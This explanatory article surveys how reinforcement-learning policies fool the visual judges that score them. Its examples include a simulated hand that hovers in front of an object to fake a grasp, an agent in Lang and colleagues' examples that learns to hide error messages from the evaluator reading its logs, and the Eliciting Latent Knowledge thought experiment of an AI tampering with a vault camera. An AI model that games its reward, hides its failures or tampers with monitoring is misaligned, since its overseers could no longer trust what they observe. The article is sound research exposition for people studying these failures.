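# Visual judges fooled by the reinforcement-learning policies trained against them

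## Training a policy on what a judge sees

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. For many tasks, the only practical source of that score is a judge that looks at images of the result, either a person watching clips or a model that takes in camera images. A system trained on such scores can learn to produce images that look right without doing the task.

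In an early case from June 2017, OpenAI, working with DeepMind, was training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) cites this as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators".

The evaluators were people. From time to time the training software showed a person two short clips of the behaviour so far, and the person chose the one that came closer to the goal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the post, set out how such choices become a reward. Each clip lasts one or two seconds. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could sit through, so a neural network called the reward model learns to stand in for the person. It assigns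 a number to every moment of a clip, and the numbers add up to a total R for that clip. The fit assumes that

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the two clips have equal totals, the network predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose clip A. If clip A's total is 2 higher, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the choices people made. The robot's controller then trains on the network's output.

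If a person prefers a clip in which the hand covers the object to one in which it gropes beside it, fitting the reward model to that choice raises the reward for the covering position. The policy then moves the hand there more often, and unless someone notices that the hand is too near the camera, the next comparisons confirm the mistake. This can happen without any intention to deceive. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to let the evaluators estimate depth, which a flat picture otherwise shows only indirectly. The post gives no figures on how well the lines worked.

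The reward model for the grasping task may never have received images. The longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the paper's reward models in an appendix. For Atari games, the model took in stacks of four 84-by-84-pixel images. For simulated robots, it was a small network with two layers of 64 units. A footnote describes the true rewards as polynomials of the "input features", which suggests that the inputs were numbers from the simulator, such as positions and velocities. Grasping is not among the paper's eight robot tasks, but if its reward model had the same design, the network had access to the hand's real position all along, and it learned to reward the wrong position because the people labelling the clips had only the picture to go on. According to the same appendix, contractors on the paper's own tasks were instructed to "only decide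 on events you actually witness in the clip".

The policy is the system being trained, in this case the controller that moves the hand. An execution is one complete attempt (also called a rollout, trajectory or episode), and a frame is a single still picture in its recording. The true outcome is whether the hand holds the object, and the perceived success is what the judge reports. A false positive is a failed execution that the judge scores as a success. Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call it gaming the reward function in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the same project.

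Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, train robot policies on a model's estimates of progress and compare perceived with true success on each task. They count high perceived success with low true success as reward hacking. When both are low, the judge correctly scores the task as unfinished, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. A low true success rate alone does not distinguish the two cases.

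*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the grasping case to an error in the human feedback, and distinguishes this from a reward model that generalises poorly from correct feedback. The 2017 method partly protected against poor generalisation because it kept collecting new comparisons from people as the policy changed, but new comparisons do not help when the picture misleads the people making them.

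### Why rely on pictures at all

In a simulator, the true outcome can be read directly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reads it from the simulated joints and contacts. In its drawer task, an execution succeeds if the robot has opened the middle drawer at least 54 mm, and the judge is never given the measured distance. With a real drawer, that measurement isn't available unless someone fits a sensor. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) draws the same contrast between simulation and uninstrumented real environments, where the robot has to extract the reward from its own sensor readings.

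The alternatives are all laborious. One can build a separate vision system to locate the objects, or instrument the workspace. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) avoided both by learning the reward from the robot's camera images, with a person labelling a tiny fraction of the states. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), more recent work on real robots still mostly depends on people labelling episodes by hand or on brittle, hand-written reward functions that took long tuning. A single experiment can produce thousands of executions to label.

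Some goals are also easier to recognise than to write down. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. Training on about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour, produced a flip that the researchers thought was much more elegant than the one their function produced.

People keep using visual judges because they can work well. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm using only rewards their model computed from camera video. The arm's success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and a person was needed only to reset the scene.

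### Kinds of visual judge

A visual judge is a person or model that scores an execution from pictures, and the score is used as the reward. Some judges see much more of the execution than others.

A frame-level judge scores each frame separately, without knowing the order of the frames or what happened between them. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train a simulated humanoid. Other judges get only the last frame, on the reasonable assumption that the end result is what matters. Robometer takes eight frames. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, gives a judge ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera plus the final view from any other camera. The people in the 2017 project watched very short continuous clips, and SOLE-R1 uses the first frame, a moving window of recent frames and its own previous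 estimate of progress.

Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results on their simulated robots if they had used single frames instead of clips.

The other difference is the judge, which may be a person or an image classifier trained on pictures labelled as success or failure for one task. An image-text similarity model needs no such labels. Rocamonde and colleagues described the goal in a short phrase and computed the reward with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image and a text match. A vision-language model can answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) give such a model an image or a short clip and ask whether the robot "successfully" did the named task.

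Video reward models are usually vision-language models trained further on robot recordings so that they return a score instead of an answer in words. Robometer, trained on over a million executions, estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame it receives. RoboReward gives the whole execution a single grade from 1 to 5.

### Testing a judge on recordings

Researchers usually test a judge on recorded attempts with known outcomes before training a policy on it. Lee and colleagues assembled 2,831 recordings of real robots with human-checked progress grades and measured how far each model's grades fell from the checked ones. Liang and colleagues tested whether predicted progress rises steadily through videos of successful attempts, and whether a judge correctly ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task.

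The results depend heavily on where the recordings come from. Lee and colleagues' two RoboReward models ranked first and fourth out of 22 on their own benchmark. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen judges on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The best judge, the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

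Accuracy depends on a cut-off score between "success" and "failure". The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a judge scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a judge gives three successes the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four failures the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

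Chen reports that RoboJev scores 0.993 on this measure for 268 held-out executions by a robot model that also appeared in its training. On 459 executions from laboratories and robots outside that training, it scores 0.890, or 0.776 when it sees only the final frame. Chen did not train a policy with RoboJev in any of these tests.

In the small example, the failure that scored 0.7 evidently looked a lot like a success. The judge scores the success higher in two of the three pairs that include this failure, and in all nine pairs that include the other three failures. The overall AUROC is the average of these two results, weighted by the number of failures of each kind, so easy failures can hide a bad result on the one that matters.

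Luo and colleagues found this with Robometer on the drawer task. Its AUROC on the starting policy's executions was a respectable .850. But it was only .539, close to chance, between successes and wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened a different drawer from the one the instruction named. The mix of outcomes they report implies an AUROC of about .91 between successes and all other failures. Most of the failures were attempts that made no progress, which almost any judge can tell from an open drawer.

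The best evidence that good test results predict good training comes from Lee and colleagues. Across several versions of a reward model and three simulated tasks, accuracy on held-out recordings correlated with the success of the policies trained with the model at r = 0.83. This strong correlation makes a test on recordings well worth doing, but it relates averages, so it does not rule out a narrow class of failures that the judge scores highly and a policy can learn to produce. The drawer result shows that such a class can exist in the starting policy's own behaviour, before training. Training adds a further difficulty. Liang and colleagues acknowledge, in describing their own model, that reward models in use often face executions unlike their training data, including failures that come out of the policy's exploration.

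### Noise, test errors and doctored images

Random scoring noise is a much milder problem than the one in the grasping case. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it when fitting their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Someone who otherwise always picks the better clip then still picks it 95% of the time, so the errors average out over many comparisons. A misleading camera angle biases everyone who sees the image in the same direction, and more comparisons from that angle would only reinforce the reward model's mistake. Models can be biased too. Navasardyan and colleagues found a systematic bias toward answering "success" when the visual evidence was ambiguous. A policy can exploit this kind of error because it recurs from one attempt to the next.

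On a fixed test set, a wrong verdict remains a single error because the recordings do not change in response to the score. In training, the policy produces the executions being judged, and each false positive earns reward that makes similar executions more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts one execution in a hundred at the start, the error would barely affect its measured accuracy, yet that kind of execution could become the policy's normal behaviour. A judge can also be wrong about any number of images that the policy never comes near producing, without affecting training.

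The comparison with adversarial images is closer. To attack an image classifier, someone alters the pixels of a given picture, by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the classifier returns a different label. A robot policy has no access to the pixels. It moves an arm, the camera takes an accurate picture, and the policy receives a score. The 2017 robot fooled people this way, with a plain view of a hand in the wrong place. A policy that generates images or video is more like the attacker because it sets every pixel, but training still changes how it draws in general rather than altering one particular picture. In both cases, nobody has to look for the judge's mistake, because training is itself a search for higher reward and leads to the mistake whenever it scores higher than what the policy was doing before.

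## What a frame cannot show

A camera turns the state of a scene into an image. The state, s, covers everything that bears on the task, including the positions of the objects and the robot's joints, which things are touching, and whether a latch has caught. If O(s) is the image and V is the judge's scoring rule, the reward is V(O(s)). *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* defines its reward in the same way, with a fixed map from states to images. If two states s and t give the same image, then V(O(s)) = V(O(t)), so the judge must give them the same score. A larger model or a more careful person would still have to score them alike if the image were all they had.

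A perfect scoring rule therefore exists if and only if no success looks the same to the camera as a failure. If a success and a failure share an image, every rule is wrong about one of them. Even when a perfect rule exists, it may still be undiscovered.

Camera noise adds little to this problem, which comes from different states that look the same to the camera. No rule can separate two states that produce the same distribution of noisy images, but with enough data, a judge can separate states whose distributions differ. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on the judgments of people who see only part of what happened. It shows that when observations are merely noisy, and the person reasons correctly about the noise, the person's choices are still enough to identify what they value.

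When a fake and the real thing produce the same image, training can favor the fake, as a small example in the appendix to Lang and colleagues shows. An agent has three actions, which for the robot hand could be doing nothing, parking in front of the object, and grasping it. Parking and a successful grasp give the same image. The designers want the hand to grasp, but with a small probability the object slips and the hand ends up empty, as if it had done nothing. Training picks parking if the judge scores the shared image above the image of an empty hand, because parking always produces the shared image, and it picks doing nothing if the judge scores the empty hand higher. No assignment of scores to the two images makes grasping the best choice.

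If a fake grasp were harder to produce than a real one, the same scores would lead training to the real grasp, and it would do no harm that the two look the same in the image.

### Depth, order, contact and persistence

A flat image records the direction of each visible surface but not its distance, and it leaves out whatever is hidden behind something else. This is how the 2017 hand fooled its judges by hovering in front of its object. More frames from the same camera add nothing while the scene is still, but they help once something moves. A hand that passes behind the object must be farther away than the object, and a hand that moves towards the camera looks larger. But the policy controls the movement, so training can favour executions without these revealing movements. A second camera at another angle shows distance more directly.

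A single frame doesn't show the order of events, and a judge can miss that order even when it receives every frame. If the reward is the sum of a frame-level judge's scores, the same frames give the same total in any order. A recording of a robot closing a drawer shows the drawer opening when played backwards, but the total is identical. The last frame is enough to tell whether the drawer was opened or closed, but it isn't enough when a robot must press a red button before a green one and then withdraw its hand. To judge that task, the judge needs frames that show both presses, in order.

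The order of events can also be lost after people have seen it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people chose between moving clips, but the reward model scored each clip by adding up rewards for individual moments. A footnote acknowledges that an undiscounted sum can be read as treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. The stacks of four images used for Atari kept order only over a very short span. Another footnote mentions a fuller remedy, which is to compute the reward from the whole sequence of observations with a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from frame to frame).

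A frame often can't show whether a robot is touching an object. Fingers that press on a cup and fingers that stop a millimetre short can look almost the same. If the cup then rises with the hand, a few more frames make contact almost certain. More frames don't help when contact changes nothing visible, as when a robot tightens a screw or pushes a plug the last bit of the way into its socket, but a force sensor would. Cause is even harder to establish. If a lamp comes on just as the robot's finger reaches the switch, a timer could have produced the same video. More frames of that execution would only confirm that the two events coincided. One would have to compare executions in which the finger reached the switch with others in which it did not.

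Extra frames help most in judging whether a state lasts. A single frame of a cup at the edge of a shelf doesn't show whether the cup is resting or falling, but a second frame usually does. Extra frames can't show what happens after the recording ends, so if every recording lasts five seconds, a cup that falls in the sixth second earns the same reward as one that stays on the shelf.

### Combining the scores of several frames

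Anyone who trains with a frame-level judge also has to decide how to combine several scores into one reward. The invented numbers below describe four attempts to put a cup on a shelf, with five frames each. In the honest execution, the robot makes steady progress and finishes. In the hovering execution, it quickly brings the cup close to the shelf and keeps it there. In the momentary pose, the cup touches the shelf in one frame and then comes away. In the late look-alike, the robot does nothing until the end, when it holds the cup in front of the shelf so that the cup seems to stand on it.

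| Execution | Frame scores | Sum | Maximum | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | .1, .3, .6, .9, .9 | 2.8 | .9 | .9 |
| Hovering | .1, .8, .8, .8, .8 | 3.3 | .8 | .8 |
| Momentary pose | .1, .2, 1.0, .1, .1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | .1 |
| Late look-alike | .1, .1, .1, .1, .95 | 1.35 | .95 | .95 |

Summing the frame scores ranks hovering above the honest execution, 3.3 to 2.8, because hovering reaches a fairly good picture early and earns 0.8 for every frame after that. Taking the maximum favors the momentary pose, and scoring only the last frame favors the late look-alike.

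The size of the sum's error depends on how long the execution lasts. If both robots stayed as they were after the fifth frame, the honest one would gain .1 on the hovering one with each further frame and draw level at the tenth. If the honest execution stopped as soon as the cup was on the shelf, after four frames, it would collect only 1.9, so finishing the task would reduce its total reward. Discounting, which counts later rewards for less, also favours hovering, because the honest execution scores higher only in the later frames.

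Two common-sense alternatives rank these executions the same way as the earlier rules. Averaging the scores ranks executions of equal length exactly as summing them does. Rewarding progress, measured as the change in score from each frame to the next, gives a total equal to the last score minus the first. All four executions start at .1, so the one with the highest last score, the late look-alike, again ranks first.

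Using the lower of the last two scores works better, giving .9 to the honest execution, .8 to hovering and .1 to the other two. But a robot that held the cup in front of the shelf one frame earlier would still score .95, and the honest execution beats hovering only because the judge scores a cup on the shelf slightly higher than a cup near it. Combining scores differently can reduce errors that come from order and persistence, but it cannot distinguish between identical images. A fake that produced the same image as the finished task would score .9 and tie with it; the .95 in the table assumes that the fake gives a slightly cleaner view.

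### Tasks beyond any sum of frame scores

Even if every frame showed the entire state, including depth and contact, a sum of separate frame scores could not express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but on nothing earlier. These rewards can use more information than a frame-level judge has, so if no Markov reward expresses a task, no sum of frame scores does either.

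The paper describes a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of executions. The rankings can be partial, so a designer need not compare every pair. A reward expresses the task if the total rewards it produces agree with that description. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Any of the four directions will do, so four policies are acceptable. When the state is the robot's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

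Their smaller example shows why. A robot has two actions available in each of two states, and its task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. The reward in one state can't depend on what the robot did in the other, so both policies can earn the maximum only if the two actions earn equal reward within each state. But then a robot that uses the same action in both states earns the maximum too.

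A picture of the grid shows where the robot is but not how it got there. Giving the judge some of that history would solve this. A judge that received the robot's last two positions as well as its current one could reward it for continuing in the same direction. A mark left on the floor could also provide this history.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked how many a reward could express. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. So the problem also arises outside contrived cases, although random sets of policies don't much resemble what people want from robots. The same paper uses counterexamples to prove that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward. It also gives an efficient algorithm that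 either constructs a suitable reward for a given task or shows that none exists, if the environment is finite and fully described. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits later papers with necessary and sufficient conditions under which particular types of reward can express particular types of task.

### Evaluators who see part of the state

Lang and colleagues assume that the policy has access to the whole state but the person judging it does not. The person sees the observations, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the execution with the higher expected return (total true reward) under that belief. The learning system treats these choices as if the person had seen the whole state.

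Let G be an execution's true return and G_obs the return that the person expects after seeing the observations. J(π) and J_obs(π) are the averages of G and G_obs over the executions of a policy π. With unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Two errors measure how far appearance departs from fact:

- overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

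Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the person estimates an expected return of .8 when the hand is only parked in front of the object, the overestimation is .8. If the person estimates .3 for a real grasp hidden behind a box, the underestimation is .7.

A policy π shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with a reference policy, the person overrates it by more on average (higher average E⁺) and it looks better overall (higher J_obs). It shows *overjustification* if the person underrates it by less on average (lower average E⁻) and it does worse (lower J). A robot that turns every part towards the camera before fitting it would be an example of overjustification if the extra time outweighed the value of the reassurance. The paper's comparison is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time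 to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes deterministic observations, meaning that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for the true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal for the true return but not for J_obs.

The proof takes a few lines. For any execution, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, and averaging gives

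average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must also go up, so average overestimation has risen, average underestimation has fallen, or both.

Those lines hold for any judge's score on the same scale as the true return, including a vision-language model's, whether or not the judge's belief is sensible. The theorem therefore applies widely but predicts rather little. It classifies how a policy can go wrong when training on appearances has picked the wrong policy, but it does not predict how often that happens or how large the loss is.

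The paper's examples give some idea of when this happens. In one, an agent is supposed to install two software packages and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator reads a log instead of looking at a picture. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns during training to hide its errors. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

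An evaluator's suspicion can also make a policy worse. In another example, a successful installation is silent by default, and an evaluator who distrusts silence pushes the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Training can even steer the agent away from a good outcome entirely because it produces the same observation as a disaster, and the evaluator gives that observation a low average score. The agent then learns a mediocre policy that is better than it looks, so a policy can be wrong even when nobody overrates it.

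A learning system can correct for an evaluator's blind spots if it has an accurate model of what the evaluator believes on seeing each observation. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four settings where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices didn't reveal how much they valued each kind of success.

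The gap between J and J_obs would close if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. An evaluator who knew that this robot always parks its hand would give the parked hand no credit, however the image looked. Lang and colleagues call this condition unrealistic. It also requires information that isn't in the image, since the evaluator would have to score the same image differently depending on which policy produced it, which a fixed V(O(s)) can't do.

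The model of the evaluator is idealised in other ways. The paper concedes that real people don't compute expected returns over complete histories of a scene. Its simulations show that the mechanism works in tiny environments, but they don't indicate how often it occurs when people or models watch real robots.

### A vault watched by a camera

In all these examples the camera is a fixed part of the set-up. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, describes a thought experiment in which the AI system can interfere with the camera. The camera films a vault that holds a diamond, and the system operates many devices for stopping burglars. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show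 next. People judge these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best.

A video of the diamond on its pedestal gets a high score. The system can produce that video by protecting the diamond, by letting it be taken and leaving a convincing fake, or by tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. If the state includes the condition of the camera, the earlier argument applies here too, because O(s) = O(t) even though the diamond is present in s and gone in t.

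The shared image has a different origin in the vault example. The robot hand used a blind spot that existed before training, and anyone who looked at the scene from the side could have found it. The vault system searches over actions that can create new blind spots, so its designers can't list them all in advance.

Most people would respond by installing more cameras, perhaps pointed at one another, and asking evaluators to look harder. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. It may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Looking harder helps only if the tampering leaves a trace in the picture.

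"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes looking for the missing fact inside the predictor, which must represent the tampering in some way to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show. One could therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The training answers come from people who have watched the video, so they fit both a reporter that honestly translates the predictor's knowledge and one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two reporters give identical answers as long as people get the training questions right, and differ only when the video misleads.

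One suggested fix is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with it in secret and label the result. The operator might exploit one of a hundred possible software flaws, while an observer checks three others and notices nothing. The operator's labels would penalise a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that checks all hundred flaws as a very thorough person would. That more thorough reporter would still miss tampering that relied on something no person understands. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

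The vault is a hypothetical argument about very capable systems. A robot arm bolted to a table can block a camera or knock it askew, but it has no obvious way to feed the camera false video. A second camera out of the arm's reach is therefore a much better safeguard here than it would be for the vault.

### Tasks that a frame does show

Many tasks avoid these problems because a single frame shows everything that matters. Rocamonde and colleagues, for example, used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, and whether it is kneeling depends only on the position of its body. They counted an execution as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps. A reward summed over frames also favours holding the pose, since a momentary pose adds very little to the total. Summing the reward, which favoured hovering in the cup example, is therefore sensible for this kind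 of task, as long as the judge scores near misses clearly lower. The paper limits itself to tasks defined by a goal state and suggests video models for other tasks.

The simulator's standard camera moves with the robot, and Rocamonde and colleagues say this can make some of their tasks impossible to evaluate. They replaced it with a fixed camera that looks slightly down on the robot. In the kneeling task, where they had already made the scene look more realistic, the new view raised the success rate from 91% to 100%.

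A given camera can show that a task succeeded only if no failure the policy can reach produces the same image as a success. In the drawer task, a camera at the side would show how far the drawer is open. A camera straight in front would show the drawer's face growing slightly larger, and an opening of 50 mm might be impossible to tell from the required 54 mm. Which drawer the robot has opened is usually much easier to see. If the image clearly shows the wrong drawer open and the judge accepts it, the judge has misread the image, and another camera would not necessarily help.

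## What a frame shows and the judge misreads

A misreading is a wrong verdict on an image that shows the right answer. A better judge can fix this, but no judge can recover a fact that the image doesn't show. Confusing the two problems wastes effort, either on adding a second camera for a judge that misreads the first one's images or on replacing a judge whose images lack the needed information.

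A judge can give a failed execution a high score because the images don't show the failure or because it misreads them. Giving the same images to a second judge can distinguish these errors. If the second judge does clearly better than chance, the images did show whether the execution succeeded. If it fails too, the images may lack that information, or the two judges may share a weakness.

### Comparing an image with a phrase

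*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* uses CLIP to compute rewards. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that has the same length for both networks. CLIP's developers trained the networks together on images and captions so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions, while those of mismatched pairs do not.

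For the kneeling task, the phrase was "a humanoid robot kneeling". The text network computes its embedding, g, once. At each time step the simulator draws a frame, and the image network computes the frame's embedding, s. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

R = (g · s) / (|g| |s|)

The cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula has no term for knees or the floor. The reward depends on what CLIP has learned about which pictures go with which words, and the colours or the background can affect it as well as the pose.

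An optional second phrase, the baseline prompt, is meant to remove some of these side effects. It describes the scene without the goal, in this case "a humanoid robot". Call its embedding b, and scale all embeddings to length 1. The method finds the point p nearest to s on the line through b and g, and mixes it with s in a proportion α:

R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

This reduces to the plain cosine when α = 0 and depends only on the frame's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" when α = 1.

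In an invented three-dimensional example, let g = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), with the third number reflecting an irrelevant feature such as lighting. A frame of the robot standing has the same embedding as b, and its cosine with g is 0.8. A frame of it kneeling in odd lighting has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), and its cosine with g is only 0.6, so the plain reward is higher for standing. The nearest point to the kneeling frame on the line through b and g is four fifths of the way from b to g. With α = 1, the reward is therefore 0.99 for kneeling and 0.80 for standing, which ranks the same two images correctly.

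The line may also leave out something that matters, so Rocamonde and colleagues tune α. In the kneeling task, the baseline prompt brought the rewards closer to a person's labels, especially for smaller CLIP models.

### Eight poses for a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the simulated humanoid on eight poses without the baseline prompt. It reached a 100% success rate on five: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of executions, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms.

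For each pose, the team made four training runs and chose the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of the paper's authors then watched videos of 100 executions, each 100 time steps long, and estimated, to the nearest quarter, how much of each one the robot spent holding the pose. An execution counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The team concedes that this procedure is very basic and might be biased, and published videos so that others could check.

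Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward makes the five perfect results more convincing. If CLIP had an easily exploited flaw in one of these tasks, the policy with the highest reward would be likely to exploit it. Instead, the rater saw the robot in the right pose.

A robot with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like a robot that is just standing. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not pick up such small differences. A person can, and the human rater was supposed to reject hands on the chest and arms that touched without crossing. If they are right about CLIP, the failures on these two poses come from misreading. Adding the baseline prompt did not fix them, and high values of α made the results worse. Standing on one leg may have failed for another reason. The humanoid has round feet, so the pose may be impossible in the simulator, whichever judge is used.

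The kneeling task gives better evidence that misreadings can be corrected. Replacing the simulator's original colours with more realistic ones raised the success rate from 36% to 91%, without changing the robot's body. Rocamonde and colleagues also compared four versions of CLIP on this task. The three smaller versions produced a success rate of 0%, and the largest produced 100%, in two training runs. Since the task and the camera stayed the same, the smaller versions must have failed to use something in the images.

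The jump from 0% to 100% came from a gradual improvement in the judge. The team computed the correlation ρ between the CLIP reward and a person's labels of whether each frame in a set showed kneeling. Their measure of error, √((1 − ρ)/2), fell smoothly as the CLIP models grew. A modest gain on labelled frames can therefore decide whether a policy learns the task at all, and the paper notes that it is hard to predict where this happens.

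From these results, the paper concludes that such rewards from a vision-language model (VLM) are "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough". The evidence comes from poses that a single frame shows well, and the paper compares trained policies across model sizes on only one of them. It leaves to future work how the rewards hold up under optimisation pressure, meaning training that keeps pushing the score higher.

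### Success detectors in 2023

Other researchers trained judges on human verdicts. For *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on recordings in which people had marked the moment of success. They tested it in a simulated house, on a real robot arm that handled gears, and on wearable-camera videos of everyday activities.

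In the simulated house, the judge's balanced accuracy was 83% on new recordings of familiar tasks and 85% when new agents performed them. Disagreements among human raters limited their accuracy to about 88%. On unfamiliar tasks, the judge scored only 59%, and a model built for the house did no better than chance. One of these tasks was to arrange four pointed objects in a square, whereas the training tasks had involved arcs and triangles. The arrangement is visible, but a judge also has to know what "square" means. On the everyday videos, the judge scored 99% on its training data and 62% on new videos.

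The gear experiment is a good example of the second-judge test. The arm inserted or removed gears of three sizes, and the robotics team had a separate image classifier for each of the six tasks. From the usual front camera, the classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate. Flamingo was 94% to 96% accurate on insertion but only 82% to 87% on removal, for which it had a fifth as much training data. Du and colleagues then switched to a back camera that neither judge had been trained on. On inserting the large gear, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 50.9%, about chance, while Flamingo scored 89.7%. That score shows that the gear was visible enough from the back, so the classifier was misreading the images.

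Flamingo received short clips in that comparison and the classifier only single frames, which gave Flamingo an advantage, though probably a small one. The classifier counted an attempt as successful if the first frame looked like a failure and the last like a success, and Du and colleagues found that adding more frames did not make it more accurate. This makes sense for the task, because an inserted gear is still visible in the last frame. More frames might still help Flamingo, or help in tasks where the order of events matters.

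In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) trained one policy for many tasks and several kinds of robot arm, using success detectors. They limited themselves to tasks whose success can be judged from the end state. Paid annotators marked the time step after which each task was complete, and a classifier learned to recognise success from the camera images at any time step. The training recordings included attempts by robot policies as well as human demonstrations, so the classifier could learn from the robots' own failures.

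Bousmalis and colleagues used the detectors to find successful attempts whose last image could serve as a goal image, and to help decide when the workspace needed a reset. A false positive could therefore add an image of a failure to the goals for later training. For the final evaluation, they counted successes by hand for accuracy.

### General-purpose models on robot recordings

These systems are now old, and current general-purpose models can judge a robot video without special training. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published the RoboReward benchmark, the most extensive of the tests described here. It uses five grades, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for a final state that meets every requirement.

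| Judge | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, larger model | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.61 |

If all five grades were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. The leading models do better, but an average error of 0.8 or 0.9 grades leaves room for serious mistakes. Newer models are not always better judges, as GPT-5.2 shows. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to plan and check many of the test items, and the human annotators could read its reasons before accepting or rejecting each item.

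The averages also hide large differences between sets of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one set, at 0.40, but its error on another was 1.49. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge in FailBench, came twelfth here. All the tested models date from 2025, so later ones may do better, but a single overall score would be a weak reason to trust any of them on a new robot.

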